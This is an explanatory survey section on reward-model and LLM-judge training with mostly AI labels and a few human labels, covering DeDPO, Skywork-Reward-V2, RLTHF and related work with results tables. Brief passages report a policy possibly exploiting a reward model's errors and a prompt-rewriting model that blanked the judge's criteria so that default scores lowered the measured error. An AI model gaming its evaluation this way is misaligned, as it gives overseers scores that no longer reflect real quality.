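*DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested nearly the same correction on image generators, with labels from people and from real AI labellers. The researchers kept the human labels on 1,250 of 5,000 image pairs. Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, labelled the other 3,750. In a separate check, it agreed with people on about 80% of pairs. PickScore, an automated model of people's preferences, rated images from each trained generator.

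| Training labels | PickScore |
|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, uncorrected | 21.71 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, corrected | 21.91 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 |

These scores are for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the smaller of two generators, and include a comparison with human labels alone. The uncorrected AI labels made the generator slightly worse and the corrected ones improved it, but the differences are small. With the larger generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the corrected model's images over the uncorrected model's in about three quarters of comparisons.

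Another result casts doubt on the explanation. When the researchers replaced Qwen with CLIP, an older model whose choices matched people's only about half the time, the uncorrected score fell to 21.46 but the corrected score was 21.90. Labels no better than guesses can't teach a generator what people like, so something else must have raised the score from 21.76 to 21.90.

The correction's effect on the human labels could be the cause. Pham and colleagues show that their corrected loss is the same as an ordinary loss with a new target for each human-labelled pair:

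target = AI label + (all pairs / human-labelled pairs) × (human label − AI label)

When people label a quarter of the pairs, the multiplier is 4. If the AI label is 0 and the human label is 1, the target becomes 4, although a normal label can't exceed 1. Such a pair pushes the generator much harder than usual. Part of the improvement may therefore come from stronger training on the human labels, which could also explain why the corrected generator slightly beat the one trained on 5,000 human labels. A run on the 1,250 human labels with a higher learning rate would help test this.

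The researchers also kept the number of human labels at about 1,200 while adding more AI labels. Without the correction, the score peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 AI-labelled pairs and fell to 21.69 with 98,000. With the correction, it stayed between 21.89 and 21.96, so adding AI labels beyond the first few thousand no longer lowered the score but barely raised it either.

The method also requires an AI labeller that has not trained on the same human labels. A labeller that has memorised them will agree with people on the pairs that are meant to reveal its errors. The measured bias will then be close to zero, and its errors on other pairs will go uncorrected. A developer who wants to use human labels both to train the labeller and to correct it therefore needs to split them into separate sets.

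### How many human labels a judge can save

For evaluation, there is an exact answer to how much a correction can save. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, considered a developer who wants to estimate a model's average score, with every answer either right or wrong. They proved that even with unlimited grades from a judge, no unbiased method can make the human labels count for more than

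1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the true ones. A correlation of 0.5 makes 100 human labels worth 133, a correlation of 0.7 makes them worth 196, and a correlation of 0.9 makes them worth 526.

Suppose half of a model's answers are good and the judge grades 25% of all answers wrongly, passing bad ones as often as it fails good ones. The correlation between its grades and the true grades is 0.5, so using the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by at most a quarter. The plain subtraction in the example with 10,000 answers would save no labels, because the difference between the judge's grades and the true grades varies as much as the true grades do. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge's grades less weight when they are less informative.

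Dorner and colleagues also proved that if the judge's rate of agreement with the true grades is no higher than the model's accuracy, ρ² is at most 0.5 and the saving is at most twofold. High agreement doesn't help by itself. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with the true grades 90% of the time but provides no information about which answers are wrong.

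In practice, the savings were often smaller. On MMLU, they exceeded twofold only for Llama 2 7B, which was much weaker than its judges. On a chatbot benchmark with GPT-4 as the judge, they stayed below twofold for all six models. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the savings a little.

The twofold limit applies when the judge is no better at judging than the model is at answering. The limit is higher when judging is easier than answering, or when the developer has enough data to train a specialised judge. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could in principle cut the number of human labels needed by up to a factor of four.

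These results are about estimating a single average. The factor of two doesn't carry over to training, because training adjusts millions of parameters and what a model learns from one pair affects its answers to others. But training has a similar obstacle, which would explain why Pham and colleagues gained so little from adding AI labels.

### Accepting some bias to reduce noise

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, studied the gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the model. They combined three versions of it:

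update = a × (human labels, small set) + b × (AI labels, large set) + (1 − a − b) × (AI labels, small set)

Setting a = 1 and b = 0 gives ordinary training on human labels, a = 0 and b = 1 gives training on AI labels alone, and a = b = 1 gives the full subtraction.

When a = 1, the update is right on average, whatever the AI's biases. But however many AI labels there are, the update's random error can't fall below S/n, where n is the number of human labels in the step and S is the variation in their gradients that the AI labels don't predict.

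Reducing a lets some of the AI's bias back in and makes the update less noisy. If B is the size of the bias in the AI-label gradient and AI labels are unlimited, the best choice is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

Suppose B² = 0.01 and S = 1. With 50 human labels, S/n is 0.02 and the best a is one third, which gives an expected squared error of 0.0067. The best unbiased correction gives 0.02, which is worse than the 0.01 from using AI labels alone. With 1,000 human labels, S/n is 0.001 and the best a is 0.91, so nearly full correction is best. A developer should therefore apply only part of the correction when human labels are scarce.

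The true values of B and S are unknown, so Frankel and colleagues' method estimates the best settings during training. They report that it beat earlier correction methods in reward model training, DPO and GRPO, with models of up to 3 billion parameters.

Human labels are harder to use for this correction in GRPO. The policy generates new answers at every step, and the judge's bias may change as the policy does, so the method needs both trusted grades and AI grades on some of the new answers at each step. People can't easily provide those trusted grades during a training run. Frankel and colleagues also allow a reward model based on human feedback to provide them, but the policy could then learn to exploit that model's errors as well.

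## Skywork-Reward-V2: human labels guiding the curation of 26 million pairs

Driss and colleagues' learned weights and Xia and colleagues' correction changed how much the AI labels counted, but not the labels themselves. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used human labels to clean the data. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, nearly all containing text written by language models, and kept the 26 million whose labels passed their checks. They trained seven reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on these pairs, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. An eighth model also learned from discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

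### People first, then judges, then reward models

The work began with 80,000 pairs from an earlier Skywork dataset. For each pair, a language model wrote a short description of the task, including how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer should contain, and a guideline for judging that pair. Annotators then checked the labels. They had to use a search engine to check facts and a language model to run any code. They could consult leading language models, but had to make the final decision themselves. If they couldn't tell which answer was better, they discarded the pair.

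The researchers call the human-verified pairs gold and the pairs labelled by LLM judges silver. In the first stage, they repeated three steps eight times:

1. They trained a reward model on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold ones.
2. For each gold pair, they took the probability p that the reward model gave to the human's choice, and fetched k similar pairs from the unchecked pool. If p was 0.5 or less, k was 8. Otherwise k was 8 × (1 − p), rounded up.
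3. A group of LLM judges labelled the fetched pairs. Each prompt included up to eight similar gold pairs with their human labels. The researchers combined repeated votes from each judge, then combined the judges.

A gold pair that the reward model got wrong therefore brought in eight similar pairs. A pair it got right brought in four if its confidence was 60%, and one if its confidence was 95%. New human labels were added to the gold set over successive rounds.

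The second stage was automated. The researchers trained another reward model, the gold model, only on human-verified pairs. They kept a pair's original label if the gold model agreed with it and so did either the best reward model from the first stage or the LLM judges. The judges were run only on pairs where the first-stage model disagreed with the label, which saved a lot of computation. Agreement is a weak requirement for a reward model, which only has to score the recorded winner higher, by any margin.

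| Stage | Pairs examined | Who checked the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 80,000 | people and LLM judges |
| First stage, eight rounds | just under 1 million | people, and LLM judges shown human labels |
| Second stage | about 39 million | two reward models, with LLM judges for disagreements |

Fewer than 20 annotators did the human labelling over about nine months. At the reported 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, they would have produced roughly 80,000 to 120,000, less than half a percent of the final dataset. Liu and colleagues estimate the cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per label, well below the $1.30 that Banerjee and colleagues assumed for a human-labelled pair. But their estimate covers only the judging, since the answers already existed, and some of the annotators were authors who worked unpaid.

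### What the human labels added

More data alone did little to improve the reward models. In an early 16-million-pair version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs in the second stage gave no improvement over the model trained on the seed data. Pooling nearly all the popular public preference datasets also produced a slightly worse reward model (68.9) than the best single dataset did (69.4).

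In the most useful experiment, the researchers repeated the first stage without human guidance, using only a reward model and LLM judges to filter the same pairs. The table shows average benchmark scores. "Reversed" means they also trained on the rejected pairs with the labels swapped.

| Training data | Seed | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered without people | 71.0 | 74.2 |
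| Filtered without people, plus reversed pairs | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus reversed pairs | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Human guidance added about 5 points with filtering alone and 8.5 points when the rejected labels were also reversed. Reversing labels added 4 points when people had guided the filter and almost nothing when they hadn't. This makes sense because reversing a label helps only if the label was wrong. If the filter often rejects good labels, reversing them will create about as many errors as it removes.

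A smaller experiment, limited to the first round, measured how much each part of the method contributed. Filtering with LLM judges that saw no human labels raised the score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Human checking raised it by 2.3 points, and showing the judges similar human-labelled pairs added another 0.9.

The way humans checked the pairs also mattered. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points. With the written descriptions the gain was 1.1 points, and with the full protocol and its tools it was 3.2. The three groups of labels covered different pairs, and reward models trained on those sets of pairs before the experiment already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may not be a real improvement. The human labels that made Skywork's method work were therefore careful judgements made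 with search engines and language models, quite different from a crowdworker's quick choices.

Liu and colleagues also relabelled the gold pairs in several ways and compared the results with the original human labels. On objective questions, judges working alone agreed with those labels 75% of the time, people without language models 81%, and judges shown similar human-labelled pairs 93%. On subjective questions, they agreed 63%, 76% and 84% of the time. The comparison favours the judges shown examples, because those examples came from the same gold set they were relabelling, and the people who made that set had used language models and the same guidelines.

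A check of the second stage is more convincing. People reviewed random samples of its decisions and agreed with 86% of those to keep a label and 92% of those to reverse one. The gold model, trained only on human-verified pairs, reached 84% and 88% on its own, so most of the benefit came from it. Two older reward models used together reached only 71% and 60%.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained on only 290,000 well-labeled pairs, or 1.8% of the early dataset, outperformed the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

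It is less clear how much human help stronger judges would need. The researchers found it too expensive to run the newest reasoning models on the whole dataset. When they combined all the project's judges and tested them directly on seven benchmarks, the group averaged 86.0, about the same as the finished 8-billion-parameter reward model. The judges were 2025 models, and those from late 2026 might close some of the gap without human examples, at least on questions with checkable answers.

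### Scores, and the series in 2026

In the table, RewardBench 2 is a harder successor to RewardBench, RM-Bench tests whether the reward model scores responses on substance rather than style, and JudgeBench uses difficult questions with known answers. The last column gives the average score across these and four other benchmarks.

| Model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average of seven |
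|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 61.3 | 74.4 | 67.6 | 70.9 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 68.3 | 78.7 | 72.9 | 75.2 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 4B | 75.5 | 81.6 | 69.5 | 77.8 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.2 1B | 64.3 | 76.3 | 65.0 | 72.3 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.2 3B | 74.7 | 81.1 | 69.2 | 77.1 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 85.8 |
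| Same, plus reversed pairs | 86.5 | 96.0 | 83.4 | 88.6 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B (previous best) | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 73.8 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 64.9 | 73.1 | 59.8 | 70.4 |

The 1.7B model beat the 70B model on average. The largest improvement was in separating quality from style. On RM-Bench's hardest pairs, where the worse answer is better presented, the 8B Llama model was right 86.5% of the time and the 70B model 54.0%. The base model also made a big difference. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B were trained on the same pairs, but their scores differed by 6.5 points.

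An outside test supports the JudgeBench result. The blog post *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* measured 82% for the model trained with reversed pairs, using the benchmark's official averaging method, which the Skywork paper had not used. That put the model just above the reasoning model o3-mini at its highest setting (80.9%), which had scored higher in the Skywork paper's table.

The series was still a strong baseline in 2026. In *Skill-RM* (2026), the 8B Llama model averaged 85.6 on the three benchmarks named in the table, while RRM-32B, a much larger reward model that reasons before it scores, averaged 77.2. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a Skywork model had the highest average on three benchmarks, but a judge that used written criteria was far better at checking whether answers followed precise instructions, scoring 81.9% against the Skywork model's 64.1%.

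The 8B model did much worse on a kind of judgement its training hadn't prepared it for. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested it on 291 pairs in which one reply drew on an assistant's stored memories about the user. People preferred that reply 45% of the time, but the reward model chose it 81% of the time when it could see the memories. It agreed with people's choices on 52.9% of pairs, less than the 55% it would have got by always choosing the other reply. When the memories were hidden, it chose the memory-based reply only 20% of the time.

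The method also leans towards clear-cut cases. Annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and followed guidelines written by language models instead of giving their own preferences. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may leave out minority preferences. Benchmarks tend to contain clear-cut pairs too, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models handle matters of taste.

### Sending people the labels most likely to be wrong

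Skywork used human labels to find a reward model's weak spots, then sent similar pairs to LLM judges. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, sent the doubtful pairs to people instead. GPT-4o first labelled every pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on its labels. They then calculated, for each training pair,

gap = score of GPT-4o's choice − score of the other answer

A large positive gap means the label fits the pattern the reward model has learned from the others. A negative gap means the reward model scores the rejected response higher, even though it was trained on the opposite label, which suggests that GPT-4o made a mistake. The method sorts the pairs by gap and finds the point near the top where the curve of sorted gaps bends sharply. If the gap there is 2, the method automatically reverses all labels with gaps below −2, and people start checking from there.

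The next reward model trains on the AI-labelled pairs with larger gaps and on the human-checked pairs, which are repeated several times so that they count for more. After a few rounds, the final reward model relabels the whole dataset. The researchers ran the rounds on a quarter of the data to save effort.

Human labels on 6% of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs raised accuracy on held-out human choices from 74.7% to 89.6%. For summaries, human labels on 7% of the pairs raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The same number of human labels on random pairs brought only marginal improvements.

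The choice of pairs wasn't enough by itself. In a run on the Anthropic data, five rounds raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without repeated rounds or dropping doubtful AI labels, the same amount of human checking reached 75.8%, practically the same as using no human labels (75.7%). A few hundred corrections can easily make little difference when thousands of mistakes remain uncorrected.

Xu and colleagues also trained policies with DPO on the relabelled data. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred each policy's answers to those of the supervised model the policy started from.

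| Labels used for DPO | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels on doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

A few human labels beat a full set, and the researchers suggest this is because their filtering removed noise from the human data. That is plausible, because a reward model that relabels everything also smooths out individual annotators' mistakes. But the accuracies on summaries are well above the rate at which people usually agree with one another, so the reference labels in these tests were probably more consistent than ordinary human labels. The gains might be smaller with typical crowdworkers.

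The method also can't detect a bias that the reward model has learned from GPT-4o, because the wrongly labelled pairs then get large positive gaps and look like the most reliable labels in the dataset. Mallen and Belrose's uncertainty-based labelling has the same limitation. A small human check of the pairs at the top, covering less than 0.1% of the data, would catch a gross misunderstanding of the task but could easily miss such a bias. Skywork's search starts from pairs people have already labelled, so it can find an error that the judges and the reward model share, provided the gold set contains examples of it.

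### A judge tuned on 15 repositories

Human labels can also be used to tune the judge's prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated software repositories from 1 to 5, and a second language model that repeatedly rewrote the judge's prompt to bring the ratings closer to engineers' scores. A prompt tuned on 15 repositories gave the same score as the engineers on 80% of them, but on 51.9% of the full set of 54.

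The drop on new repositories was probably steeper than that. The 54 appear to include the original 15, so 12 of the 28 matches would have come from repositories used for tuning. That leaves 16 matches among the other 39, or 41%.

Overfitting is the obvious explanation, but not the only one. Engineers had scored only the 15 repositories. A language model tuned to the engineers' scores produced the reference scores for the other 39, so some of the mismatches may be that model's mistakes. The 80% was also very uncertain because it came from only 15 repositories, and the true rate could have been anywhere from about 55% to 93%.

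Four rounds of rewriting the scoring criteria left agreement on the full set at or below the original 46.3%. Asking the judge to write an explanation before giving a score, with the criteria unchanged, raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, a gain of only five repositories.

In an earlier prototype, the rewriting model replaced all the scoring criteria with a placeholder, and the judge stopped giving ratings. The software filled in a 3 for every missing score. Since most human scores were near the middle, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken prompt. A developer who tunes a judge on a few human labels needs to hold out others for testing and read the winning prompt.

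### When benchmark scores predict usefulness

Most of the evidence for Skywork's method is benchmark accuracy, but in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) found a case where accuracy was misleading. They built reward models for images and text by adding one small scoring layer to a frozen Qwen3-VL model. The first versions learned, without human preference labels, to score a caption from the web above an altered copy, such as one that changed a red fence to blue.

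The researchers then trained a new version on the policy's mistakes. The policy wrote 16 captions or answers for each prompt, and automatic checks separated the good ones from the bad ones. For captions, the check looked for mentions of objects that weren't in the image. This gave 3,462 training pairs.

The new reward model scored 61.5% on the benchmark VL-RewardBench, lower than two of the earlier reward models, which scored 66.9% and 68.2%. But it was better at picking captions. The policy's single most likely caption mentioned an absent object about 37% of the time. Using the new reward model to choose among 16 captions lowered that rate to 32%, whereas using an earlier one raised it to about 40%. This is probably because the benchmark's pairs contain other models' mistakes, while the new reward model had learned to recognise this policy's mistakes.

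The same check supplied the training labels and measured the result, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds of error. The improvement also came from choosing among finished captions, not from training the policy. When Li and colleagues trained the policy with DPO, pairs labelled by the checks lowered the rate from 44.6% to 41.4%, but random pairs lowered it to 41.2%. Pairs chosen by an earlier reward model, which had a higher benchmark score, lowered it to 39.0%. They didn't train a policy on the new reward model's choices, so the experiment can't show that a lower-scoring reward model is better for training.

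However, *RewardBench 2* (Malik et al., 2026) reports that scores on its benchmark correlate highly with results from both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. Skywork's own reinforcement learning runs also show a correlation, but only for a broad set of benchmarks. The last two columns show the trained policies' average scores on four tests of general instructions.

| Reward model used for training | Original RewardBench | Average of seven benchmarks | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy |
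|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | – | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Older Skywork, 8B | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Older Skywork, 27B | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork V2, 4B | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork V2, 8B | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The seven-benchmark average ranked the four reward models correctly for both policies. A developer relying on the original RewardBench would have chosen the older 27B model over the newer 4B one, which trained better policies. Four reward models from one company are a small sample, and the newer ones may have had an advantage because the training prompts came from Skywork's own preference data. Li and colleagues recommend a more direct test of how well a reward model picks the best answer written by the policy it will be used with.
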